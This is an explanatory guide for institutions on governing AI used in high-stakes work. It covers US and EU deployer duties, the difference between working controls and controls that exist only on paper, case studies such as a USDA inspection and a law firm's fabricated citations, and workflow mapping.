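# What institutions need in place before deploying AI in high-stakes work

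## What it means to deploy AI in high-stakes work

An institution deploys an AI system when it uses that system in its own work. For example, a hospital might use software to sort X-rays by urgency, a bank might use a model to score loan applications, and a public agency might use a language model to draft letters telling people which benefits they will receive. Such work is high-stakes because an error can seriously affect someone's health, safety, liberty, income, rights or access to services. The people affected rarely chose the system. David Bates of Harvard University said at a June 2024 workshop that hospitals could inform patients that AI played a part in their care, but patients could not opt out of its use (National Academies, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management*, 2025).

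Many institutions buy their AI systems from a vendor, the company that supplies the system or a product containing it. The institution that uses the system is the deployer. The vendor and the deployer have different knowledge and powers, and the deployer must prevent many of the problems that arise in practice.

### The same model at low and high stakes

How much harm a model can do depends largely on how an institution uses its output. Suppose a clinic has a model that scores how likely each patient is to miss an appointment. If the clinic sends an extra text message to patients with high scores, a patient wrongly given a high score gets an unnecessary reminder. If the clinic instead books a second patient into the same slot, both may arrive, and one of them can still be sick and waiting when the doctor goes home.

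The stakes of using a language model to summarize documents depend on how the summary is used. If the model leaves a sentence out of the minutes of a staff meeting, the omission is a nuisance. But an asylum officer may also rely on a model's summary to prepare for an interview. If that summary leaves out an earlier imprisonment and the officer never opens the full file, the omission can determine the outcome, even though the officer formally makes the decision.

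An AI agent takes actions through software tools, as well as producing text or scores. If an agent with access to a room calendar moves a meeting to the wrong floor, someone can move it back, but the same agent with access to benefit records can stop a family's payment before anyone has looked at the case. Testing the model alone would not distinguish the harmless use from the dangerous one.

### What only the deployer controls

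The deployer decides which cases reach the system. At the National Academies workshop, Missy Cummings of George Mason University gave the example of Cruise, a robotaxi company that expanded to San Francisco without training its cars enough on articulated buses. She concluded that nobody should assume a system built for one context will work in another. Cruise built and ran its own cars, but an institution that buys a system takes the same risk whenever it uses the product on patients, claimants or documents unlike those the vendor had in mind, and the vendor may never learn of it.

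The deployer also decides who acts on the output and what that person can do about it. Cummings described another case in which people could monitor autonomous vehicles but could not intervene to prevent a crash. A vendor can recommend that a person check each result, but it cannot give that person the time to do so or the authority to overrule a result that a department head wants to keep.

Institutions that deploy AI also have to deal with its errors. New York City deployed a chatbot to help businesses understand the laws they had to follow, and the news outlet The Markup reported in 2024 that it gave out wrong information. Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society pointed out at the workshop that employees and renters whose rights a misinformed business violated had to work out for themselves which law it had broken, and then file a complaint. A better model would have made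 fewer mistakes, but the city would still have had to create a way to find and repair the rest.

Vendors also control a great deal, including the training data, design, updates and instructions for use. EU law makes a similar distinction between vendors and the institutions that use their systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is whoever uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. An institution that gives a general-purpose product a new purpose that counts as high-risk legally becomes the provider of that system and takes on the provider's heavier duties.

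### Policy, control and operating evidence

A policy is a written statement of what people should do, while a control prevents, detects or corrects a specific error or misuse. Institutions often mistake having a policy for having a control.

A benefits office may have a policy that staff must check every AI-drafted decision letter before filing it, but a caseworker can ignore that policy on a busy afternoon without consequence. If the filing software rejects an AI-drafted letter until a named caseworker has recorded a check, the office has a control, because the software changes what can happen to the letter. Operating evidence is the record that the control acted on real cases: the letters the software held back, the corrections caseworkers made, and the names and dates. An office without these records may still have a working control, but it can't show that the control works.

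Even the filing lock ensures only that someone recorded a check, and a tired caseworker can record one without reading the letter. If that becomes the habit, the lock becomes a ceremonial control that makes the office look careful to outsiders while the letters go out as the model wrote them. Corrections to the letters are therefore better evidence that caseworkers are reading them than ticks are.

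In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that teams often point to an organisational chart when they need to show human oversight. IAPP says the evidence should instead consist of a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the event that triggers an intervention, the route for escalation and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

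### The rules for US federal agencies

Two general legal regimes set out a deployer's obligations. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how federal agencies manage themselves, issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. The memorandum binds federal agencies but exempts national security systems, and it exempts the intelligence services from its risk practices. It does not bind private hospitals or banks, though they can adopt the practices it lists.

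The duties attach to "high-impact" AI. Under OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
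- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

A high-impact use still counts as high-impact when a person is in the loop. OMB also presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including patient diagnosis, risk assessments of individuals by law enforcement, decisions on benefits, and hiring and firing in the federal workforce. An official who thinks a listed use falls outside the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer.

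The legal definition depends largely on the words "principal basis", which are open to argument because an agency can say that a score was one input among several. Yet in the same memorandum, OMB treats AI as posing risks even when the system "merely informs" a decision, or when the people involved do not know how much it influenced them. An agency that applies only the legal definition can therefore miss influence that OMB counts as a source of risk.

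For high-impact uses OMB requires seven minimum practices.

| Practice | What the agency has to do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for expected real-world outcomes and plan how to reduce the risks. An agency without access to the model must query the service and observe its outputs, or send the vendor test data and obtain the results. |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, expected benefit, data, costs, possible effects on the public and dates for reassessment. A reviewer from the agency who took no part in development comments, and the person who accepts the risk signs. |
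| Ongoing monitoring | Test and review the use periodically, where feasible, to catch changes in the system, its data or its setting. |
| Training | Train and assess operators on the particular system and the way the agency uses it. |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight and accountability that suit the use, with a fail-safe where practicable. |
| Remedies and appeals | Give people timely human review and a chance to appeal negative effects, when appropriate. |
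| Feedback | Let end users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use what they say. |

OMB does not set a maximum error rate, a minimum test size or a share of outputs that a person must read. It leaves those choices to the agency, and phrases such as "where feasible" give the agency more discretion. Agencies have to fill the gap with what *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, calls "intermediate instruments", the governance tools that turn high-level principles into structures and procedures people can follow.

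Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the practices. An agency must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply. At least one department missed that deadline, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, published in May 2026.

The memorandum allows two exceptions to the practices. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies it, but the agency must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. The second exception is a waiver of a particular requirement. Only the Chief AI Officer can grant one, on a written finding that meeting the requirement would raise the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days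 and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. The memorandum gives members of the public no rights of their own, so the pressure to comply has to come from inside government.

### The rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems as high-risk mainly by the use their provider intends. One high-risk group, listed in Annex III, covers stand-alone systems in fields including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to a 2026 summary in National Law Review. The other, tied to Annex I, covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices.

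Article 26 (full text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page) sets duties for deployers of either kind. They must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must also monitor the system as it runs. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend its use. After a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, they must give notice immediately, starting with the provider.

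Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as those logs are under their control. A vendor may hold the logs on its own servers, so an institution that will later need them as evidence of how the system operated has to secure access by contract. Under the same article, employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace. An institution that uses an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people that it does so. A public authority may not use a system that is missing from the EU's database if the Act requires its registration.

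Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which a deployer completes before first use. It covers fewer institutions: public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It applies only to Annex III systems, and not to those for critical infrastructure. Diagnostic software that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device thus comes under Article 26 and escapes Article 27. The assessment has to describe:

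- the process in which the deployer will use the system, and for how long and how often
- the groups of people whom it is likely to affect, and the specific harms that they face
- the arrangements for human oversight
- the measures that the deployer will take if the harms occur, including internal governance and a way to complain

The deployer then notifies the authority of the results, and updates the assessment when the facts change.

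None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Legislators cited delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. The Omnibus also made Article 27 somewhat lighter by letting deployers reuse parts of the impact assessment they have already done under data protection law, and the EU's AI Office is to supply a template.

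The high-risk rules apply to a system put into service before 2 December 2027, such as a bank's credit-scoring system, only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

These dates can change, so institutions should check the current text before planning a project around them. OMB's memorandum replaced one that was barely a year old, and the EU postponed its deadline for Annex III systems six days before it was due to take effect. The required work is less likely to change. Both regimes require an institution to assess the use beforehand, assign capable people to oversee it, monitor the system in operation and be able to stop it.

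### The order of the work

These tasks have an order because most of them depend on others. An institution first has to learn to tell controls that work from those that exist only for show, or it will misjudge whatever it puts in place. It then needs a workflow map, a step-by-step description of the work that marks where AI output enters and which decisions it affects. The map shows who should be the accountable owner, the named person with the authority and budget to restrict or stop the system. That owner can set the deployment conditions, the written limits on purpose, cases, users and reliability. The institution can then see which of the vendor's assurances cover its own use and what it still has to test on its own cases. The tests show how often and in what ways the system errs. The institution needs to know this before it can sensibly staff human review, choose the limits for monitoring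 or prepare a fallback (the way staff do the work with the system switched off). The last step is the owner's decision whether to go live, based on all of this.

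## How to tell a control that works from one that exists on paper

### Why institutions adopt arrangements that change nothing

Sociologists described ceremonial controls long before any institution wrote an AI policy. In *Institutionalized Organizations: Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt the same departments, job titles and procedures because society has come to regard them as the proper way to run a school, a hospital or a company. The usual explanation had been that these structures help people coordinate complicated work. Meyer and Rowan argued that having them makes an organisation look legitimate, which brings funding, licences and customers even if the structures don't improve the work.

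An organisation's accepted formal structure often fits its daily work badly, because general rules can get in the way in particular cases. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations cope by "decoupling" the structure from the work. Organisations keep the structure for outsiders to see, let staff work in whatever way seems necessary, and avoid inspecting the work closely because that would expose the difference. This can happen without anyone lying. Managers assume in good faith that staff follow the procedure, and staff assume that somebody else is checking.

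Suppose an insurer asks a hospital how it governs the software that helps its radiologists read X-rays. The hospital can send its policy the same day, and the insurer can read it in an hour. To find out whether radiologists look at the image before they accept the software's result, someone would have to spend a week in the reading room or review several hundred cases, so most outsiders ask for the policy. A hospital that spends its small budget on documents gets the same approval as one that spends it on checking cases, and gets it more cheaply. After a few years, it has excellent documents but knows little about how its radiologists use the software.

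More auditing does not necessarily help. *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), a study of the growth of auditing in Britain by the accounting scholar Michael Power, argues that auditors rarely examine the work itself. They examine the organisation's system for controlling it, checking, for example, whether a procedure exists and whether someone signed. Organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. Sometimes this leaves the work unchanged, and sometimes staff give up time and judgment to produce the records auditors want. An institution that demands evidence that a control is operating can cause the same problem. If a benefits office counts corrections to AI-drafted letters as proof that caseworkers read them, some caseworkers will make a trivial edit to every letter, such as changing a comma, whether or not they have read it.

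Staff may also bypass a control because it is too slow. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations and found that some organisations still applied reviews designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. According to Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (2026), some teams stop asking for permission when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval. AWS sells AI services and gains from quick approvals, but the effect is plausible. Managers would have trouble seeing it, because the review board would still meet and examine every application it received, even though it received fewer.

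### Five questions to ask about a control

Meyer and Rowan's theory explains why controls tend to drift away from the work. It cannot show whether a particular control has done so. For that, an institution can ask five questions:

1. **Which error does the control address?** The answer should be a specific mistake or misuse, such as "the letter states the wrong benefit amount". "AI risk" is too vague to check.
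2. **Where in the work does it act?** Someone should be able to point to the step, the screen or the meeting.
3. **Can it stop or change an outcome?** If the control has only ever produced advice, someone has to be willing to act on that advice.
4. **What record shows that it did?** Blocked letters, corrected outputs and refused projects count. A record that the control exists does not.
5. **Who would notice if it ceased?** If the control stopped tomorrow and nobody would find out before the next audit, it may have stopped already.

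Many senior managers may struggle to say which error a control addresses. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) asked 975 senior executives in 21 countries to identify the right controls for five AI risks. On average 12% answered correctly, and chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. EY decided which answers were right and sells advice on the subject, so the exact share deserves little weight, but the result is still poor for people who approve such controls.

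The table applies the questions to five common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Which error? | Where does it act? | Can it stop or change an outcome? | What record shows that it did? | Who would notice if it ceased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that staff must check AI-drafted text | Invented or wrong statements | Wherever a member of staff remembers it | Only if a manager enforces it | None from the policy alone; a signature shows that someone received it | Probably nobody |
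| Yearly training module with a quiz | Often "misuse" in general; a better module covers the known errors of one system | Weeks or months before the work | Only through what staff remember | Completion rates show attendance; better evidence is that trained staff catch more errors | The training office would miss the course, but not its effect |
| Ethics committee that reviews proposed uses | Unsuitable purposes and foreseeable unfairness | Before purchase or launch | Yes if it can refuse a project, no if it only advises | Projects it refused or sent back for changes | Project teams, who may welcome the shorter wait |
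| Vendor certificate | Whatever the certifier examined, often the vendor's management procedures | At the vendor, before purchase | It can prevent a purchase, but not a wrong output | A product the institution turned down for lack of one | The purchasing office, when the certificate expires |
| Network block on public chatbots | Staff pasting confidential records into them | On the institution's network, when staff try to connect | Yes on that network, no on a private phone | A log of refused connections | Perhaps nobody, since staff who get through have no reason to report it |

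Whether a control works depends on details that its name does not reveal. Two hospitals may have ethics committees with the same membership and terms of reference, but only one of the committees has ever refused a project. A vendor's certificate can be good evidence about the vendor but no evidence about how the hospital uses the product.

The network block doesn't depend on anyone remembering it, which makes it look like the strongest arrangement in the table, but it can fail unnoticed. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 managers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and 31% reported that staff were using unapproved tools. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) quotes a manager at a Canadian healthcare company who said that "blocking access doesn't work" and admitted to uploading company information to a personal AI app. A log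 of refused connections doesn't record what people do on their own phones, so if refusals fall, staff may have learned to respect the rule or found a way around it.

An audit in New York State shows how a policy can fail when agencies don't recognize which systems it covers. The state's technology office issued an AI policy in January 2024, and the State Comptroller then examined its use in four agencies, including the Office for the Aging and the Department of Motor Vehicles. Agencies had to interpret the policy on their own, according to *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*, a summary by the algorithm-auditing company BABL AI. The Office for the Aging was unsure whether the policy covered its AI companion device for older people. The Department of Motor Vehicles had its own oversight policy but exempted its facial recognition system, although the state's guidelines clearly count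 such systems as AI. Some staff had learned to use AI tools, but none had been trained on risks such as algorithmic bias. No agency regularly checked its systems for accuracy, bias or reliability.

### Design and operation

Financial auditors test both the design of a control and its operation. They first ask whether the control would prevent or catch the error if competent people followed it. They then check that people did follow it over the whole period, and that they had the authority and skill to do so. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets audit standards for US listed companies, requires both tests in its standard AS 2201.

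A control can fail because it is badly designed or because staff don't carry it out, and the two failures need different fixes. Suppose a bank checks its credit model every month against the same file of applicants from 2022. Even if staff never miss a month, the check can't detect that this year's applicants are different, so the bank has to redesign it. A benefits office might have a well-designed rule that two people must read each letter that stops a payment, but too few staff to follow it. Rewriting the rule wouldn't help, because the office needs more readers or fewer letters.

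AS 2201 also ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually give. Asking people about it gives the least, followed by watching them do it, inspecting the documents it produces, and performing the control again independently. Asking alone is never enough. For the benefits office's filing lock, an auditor could:

- ask caseworkers whether the lock works
- watch them file letters for a morning
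- inspect the record of letters it held back
- try to file an unchecked letter and see whether the software refuses it

Leaders' confidence in a control is weak evidence that it works. AvePoint, a company that sells data governance software, surveyed 750 enterprise leaders about their ability to prevent unauthorised AI-related access to data. According to IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents*, 72% of those who were "very confident" had experienced an incident of that kind in the previous 12 months, as had 62% of those who were "extremely confident". The share was smaller in the more confident group, but an assessor who relied on either group's word would usually have been wrong.

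Before launching a system, an institution has no live cases to show that its controls work, but it can examine their design and then rehearse them. During a trial, staff can try to file a letter that the lock should block, or practise switching the system off. A successful rehearsal is evidence that the control can work. The institution can only learn after launch whether the control still works on a busy afternoon in its second year.

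### The inspection at the US Department of Agriculture

An inspection at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) shows how much an inspector's view of a programme can depend on the evidence requested. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the USDA Office of Inspector General examined how the department governed the 82 AI uses listed as operational in its 2024 inventory. As part of the inspection, the office compared the department's progress with the deadlines in OMB's memorandum M-25-21.

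| Requirement | Deadline | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a Chief AI Officer | 2 June 2025 | Yes |
| Develop a compliance plan | 30 September 2025 | Yes |
| Publish an AI strategy | 30 September 2025 | Yes |
| Publish an inventory of AI uses | Every year | Yes |
| Update internal policies to cover AI | 29 December 2025 | No |
| Develop a policy on generative AI | 29 December 2025 | No |
| Put the minimum practices for high-impact AI in place | 3 April 2026 | No |

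The department could name its AI officer and produce its AI plan, strategy and inventory. The inspectors then asked whether anyone had authorised the AI systems. Departmental rules require every IT system to have an "authorisation to operate" before use, a formal decision in which a senior official reviews the security evidence, can demand changes, and accepts the remaining risk. The inspectors cite a 2014 departmental regulation for this duty, so it was more than a decade old.

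Of the 82 uses, 73 (89%) had gone into operation without an authorisation. The department had not entered those 73 in its system for tracking security assessments either. The other nine had an authorisation, but two of them were missing required documents in the tracking system, so seven uses had both the authorisation and the documents.

The inspectors also chose eight uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact, and asked for the reviews that should have determined whether they were. The department had not performed or documented these reviews. Because the inspectors chose the eight deliberately, the result can't be generalized to the other 74. The inspectors' wording leaves open the possibility that officials considered some cases without recording it, but an official who now has to defend one of these systems has no review to cite.

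The inventory met its requirement because the department published it every year. Yet the inspectors could not verify that it was complete or accurate, because the department compiled it by asking the owners of AI uses to report them once a year. The inventory therefore misses uses whose owners forget to report them or don't realise that their software contains AI. The inspectors warned that this method can create a false sense of security and contribute to shadow AI, the use of AI without the institution's approval or knowledge. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller likewise criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools, and that the city's technology office replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of them. That number does not show how many tools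 went unreported.

The USDA case is only partly an example of controls that existed on paper, because the department was short of documents too. It had missed both policy deadlines, and officials told the inspectors that they had not updated or developed any policies or procedures. The inspectors attributed this to the department putting the adoption of AI ahead of the controls. Overwork could have produced much the same result, since the requirements that the department met also had the earlier deadlines or were already routine. An authorisation to operate is mainly a security decision, so its absence does not show that any system gave wrong answers. The inspectors warned of possible data breaches but reported none.

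The department agreed to all four recommendations. Under one, it will add an AI checklist to every IT purchase, and the Chief AI Officer or a delegate will approve or deny each submission. This is a better design than an annual survey because someone can refuse a purchase before it is made. But to close the recommendation, the department only has to submit a copy of the checklist. The others also close when it submits documents: a template, a regulation, a record of a policy review and a description of a process. None of the four requires the department to report how many purchases it has refused or how many of the 73 uses now have an authorisation. Anyone who wants to know whether the repairs worked should ask for those two numbers.

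### What large companies say about their own controls

Private companies rarely have an inspector general, so the evidence about them comes mostly from surveys. In September 2026 EY published the results of one in *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026). EY has a commercial interest in the answers because it is paid to close gaps between policy and control. Its service page, *Know Your AI*, offers clients help with AI accountability through "evidence, controls and human oversight".

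*EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), a governance adviser's commentary, reports the main results of a survey of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. 98% of the companies had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% of respondents conceded that they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems. At least about twelve in thirteen of the companies that could not detect such agents therefore had a policy that they could not enforce against an agent they did not know about.

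The other 74% did not admit to lacking working detection, but that does not mean they had it, and AvePoint's results suggest caution about such answers. Admissions of failure are more believable because executives have little reason to invent them. In the EY survey, 47% acknowledged that their organisation had bypassed governance to deploy AI faster. Gonzalez (2026) also reports this figure in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*. In an earlier poll of 500 leaders in the US technology industry, EY (2026) found that 52% of department-level AI initiatives ran without formal approval or oversight.

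A review that people can skip to meet a deadline fails the third question, whether it can stop an outcome, when someone most wants to go ahead. The 47% figure does not measure how often this happened, because a company that skipped one form across hundreds of projects would count the same as one that skipped them routinely. In the same survey, 36% reported an AI incident with material negative effects, but the published figures do not link those incidents to the bypassed reviews. With 202 respondents, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points for a figure near 50%.

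The most useful result Neely reports is that 92% of companies that put deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews went on to change deployment decisions. This result also suits EY best, since it sells such reviews, and a reviewer who looks hard will nearly always find something. The 92% is therefore weak evidence that the reviews were worth their cost. The changed decisions are better evidence, because they show that a review could alter what happened. Neely suggests that managers ask when an assurance review last changed a deployment decision at their company. He would take "never" as a sign that the record is untested.

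IBM, which also sells AI governance products, surveyed more than 3,200 senior executives in Europe and the Middle East, and 98% said their organisations had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. Eight in ten said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year. Only 40% of those organisations cited a change to their AI governance policy or framework in response, according to IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026). Some incidents need no new policy, and a company may have fixed the fault in other ways. But a board that hears of an incident and changes nothing at all is not exercising control.

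### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

A law can have the same problem as a company's policy. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers and employment agencies that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a "bias audit" with statistics on how people of different sexes and racial groups fare when the tool is used. Gutierrez and Metaxa (2025) collected every such audit they could find from July 2023, when the law took effect, to early November 2024. They found 116, and report extensive difficulty locating them and extracting information from them. Without a count of the employers that use such tools, nobody can say whether 116 is most of the audits that should exist or a small fraction.

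The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and the State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement in December 2025. According to his statement, reproduced by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble identifying employers that broke the law, particularly when they did not disclose their use of AI or post a bias audit. Job applicants were often unaware that an AI tool was screening them. He also judged the department's handling of complaints inadequate. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department has committed to adopting most of his recommendations.

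Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law, because the people affected often do not know they have grounds to complain. An employer that ignores the law and publishes nothing is much harder to find than one that publishes a clumsy audit, which researchers, journalists and regulators can criticise. An institution that learns of AI errors only from the people affected can have the same problem. If claimants do not know that a model drafted their letters, a lack of complaints about the model is very weak evidence of its accuracy.

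### A law firm whose AI policy nobody applied

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama sanctioned three lawyers at the firm Butler Snow for filing invented citations. The order describes in unusual detail how a sensible policy failed. As early as June 2023, the firm's general counsel had emailed every lawyer a warning that a language model's output can look perfectly researched and be wrong. The email required lawyers to get written permission from a practice group leader before using such a tool for research and to check every result by traditional methods.

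In May 2025 the firm was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a lawsuit by a prisoner. One lawyer drafted two motions and sent them to his supervisors. A partner, the assistant leader of the practice group, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two arguments and added the results without looking them up. The drafting lawyer checked the additions for grammar and typos but not the citations, because he did not usually check citations his supervisors added. The group leader did not review one motion, and he skimmed the other and replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes. The firm filed the two motions with five false citations between them, and the prisoner's side noticed.

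The policy identified the right error, and its requirement to ask first and then check was reasonable on paper. But both steps depended on the lawyer who wanted to save time, and neither blocked a finished motion from being filed. Three lawyers could have caught the problem with the citations, but each relied on another to have checked them. The court observed that even a spot check would have quickly revealed the problem.

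The firm also missed a warning sign. In describing its strict limits on AI, the group leader told the court that he had never received or approved a request to use ChatGPT for research. After almost two years under the rule, this could equally have meant that lawyers were using it without asking. His deputy had already used ChatGPT for background searches on a witness and for surveys of prison policies. If an approval process has never received a request, someone should find out what people are doing instead.

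The error seems to have been rare. Butler Snow hired another firm to check the citations in filings that the lawyers in the case had worked on in Alabama's federal courts and the regional appeals court since April 2023. A team of 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications. This counts in the lawyers' favour. It also explains how they could go so long without checking each other's citations, because skipping the check had no visible effect as long as the drafts contained no fabrications.

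The court publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. It released the firm without sanction, finding that it had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct" and had responded seriously afterwards. The policy helped the firm's standing with outsiders even though it hadn't prevented the misconduct, which fits Meyer and Rowan's theory. But the ruling doesn't mean the court thought the control was effective. The judge had to decide whether the firm had acted in bad faith, and a firm can show that it didn't much more easily than it can show that its control works.

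Afterwards Butler Snow promised a new procedure. Before any document goes to a court, someone must confirm that every legal citation in it exists, is accurate and is relevant. This moves the check to the point of filing and applies it to every citation, whoever added it and however they found it, so it doesn't depend on a lawyer admitting to using AI. The order records only the promise, so the firm would still need to show that motions cannot go out without the check and that the check has caught mistakes.

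### What a policy is still needed for

Defenders of policies can point to the same cases. A written policy assigns a duty to someone, and without it a manager who finds an unchecked letter may not be able to say who should have checked it. A policy also makes a breach punishable, whereas a lawyer at a firm without one could have tried to plead ignorance. The Butler Snow partner admitted that he knew of the firm's policy and had not complied with it, and the court judged him more severely because the firm had warned him. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reported that the judge also cited the firm's warnings and controls as a reason why a fine and a reprimand would not suffice.

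Documents also give inspectors a standard to measure against. USDA inspectors could count 73 unauthorised systems because a regulation required authorisation, and New York's Comptroller could assess the enforcement of Local Law 144 because the city had passed it. Without these written rules, the same conduct would have been much harder to recognise as a failure.

Some controls cannot exist without a policy. Before a benefits office can build its filing lock, it has to decide which letters count as AI-drafted, who may check them and what a check consists of. An ethics committee can't refuse a project until someone gives it that power. In these cases the policy is part of the control's design, but the control still needs staff, software or money to operate.

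The less likely a breach is to be discovered, the less an institution can rely on a policy alone. Punishment deters people who expect to be caught, and the Alabama judge complained that even courts' reprimands and modest fines were not deterring lawyers. Lawyers are also easier to catch than most people who use AI at work, because they file their citations in public and their opponents have good reason to check them. When a caseworker sends out a letter without reading it and the benefit amount is wrong, the only other person who sees it may be a claimant who assumes the amount is right.

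## Mapping where AI output influences decisions

An institution can only put a check in the right place if it knows where AI output enters the work. A workflow map records this, and an institution can draw one in five steps:

1. List every use of AI, including features inside purchased software and tools that staff use without approval.
2. Choose a use that could seriously affect someone, and follow one real case from arrival to outcome.
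3. Mark each point where AI output enters.
4. At each of those points, record who sees the output, what that person can change, and what happens if nobody acts.
5. Grade how much the output influences the decision.

An institution can start mapping before it finishes listing its AI uses. A hospital that knows it sorts referrals with software can map that work now, while someone else looks for uses it doesn't know about.

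### List uses as well as products

Listing AI products is easier than listing their uses, but staff can use one product for purposes with very different stakes. In May 2025, Derbyshire Constabulary, an English police force, authorised officers to use Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot to help draft reports and summarise information. It barred them from entering operational, sensitive or personal data. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, is investigating a detective's use of the tool up to June 2026. According to IOPC (2026), the detective allegedly entered case data and used AI to create policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions. If the allegations are true, an inventory with the entry "Copilot, approved" would have been correct for more than a year without showing any of these uses.

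A more useful entry describes who does what with the output, for example: "Housing officers use the assistant to summarise tenants' complaints before deciding which homes to inspect." That sentence identifies the decision and the people it affects. The entry also needs to include the product's name, the data that staff put into it, and who supplied the information and when.

AI can enter an institution's work without anyone buying an AI product. Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* points out that Google now includes AI-generated overviews in its search results, that Microsoft has built Copilot into its Edge browser, and that updates or plug-ins can add AI functions overnight. An employee who has used the same search page for ten years may not think of it as an AI tool. New York's Office for the Aging had a similar difficulty with its companion device.

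It therefore helps to ask staff about functions they can recognise, such as whether any software they use ranks, scores, summarises, transcribes, translates or suggests text. A "yes" doesn't prove the product contains AI, since a simple formula can also rank cases, but the institution can then ask the vendor. A formula that determines who waits longest is probably worth mapping too.

### Following one letter through a hospital

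The hospital in this example and its figures are invented, and the figures stay the same wherever the hospital appears below. Every day it receives 500 referral letters, in which family doctors ask for a specialist to see a patient. Of these, 25 are urgent, meaning that waiting for a routine appointment could seriously harm the patient. An AI system reads the letters and flags those it classifies as urgent. It catches 23 of the 25 urgent letters and wrongly flags 38 of the 475 others. Clinicians read the 61 flagged letters.

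To draw the map, someone picks a letter that arrived this morning and follows it, sitting with each person who handles it. The result might look like this:

| Step | AI output that enters | Who sees it | What they can change | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning software turns the letter into text | The text | Nobody, as a routine | Nothing | Any misread word goes on to the next step |
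| The system classifies the letter | A flag, or no flag | A clinician if there is a flag, otherwise nobody | Nothing yet | An unflagged letter goes to the routine waiting list |
| A clinician reads a flagged letter | The flag, beside the full letter | The clinician | Whether the patient counts as urgent | The letter stays in the clinicians' queue |
| A clerk books the appointment | The label "urgent" or "routine" | The clerk | The date, but not the label | The patient has no appointment |

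The hospital might not list the scanning software as an AI system, because it thinks of the software as part of the scanner. But if the software misreads a faint "not" in a doctor's letter, the classifier works from the wrong text. Following an actual letter through the process is a good way to find such steps. If the mapper instead asks the department head to describe the process, the department head will probably start with the classifier.

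The last column is often the most useful. A flagged letter that a clinician fails to act on stays in a queue where colleagues can see it, but if nobody acts on an unflagged letter, the patient joins the routine list. This happens to 439 letters a day, including the two urgent letters that were missed. The hospital could truthfully say that a clinician reads every letter flagged as urgent, but a visitor who took this to mean every urgent letter would be wrong about two patients a day.

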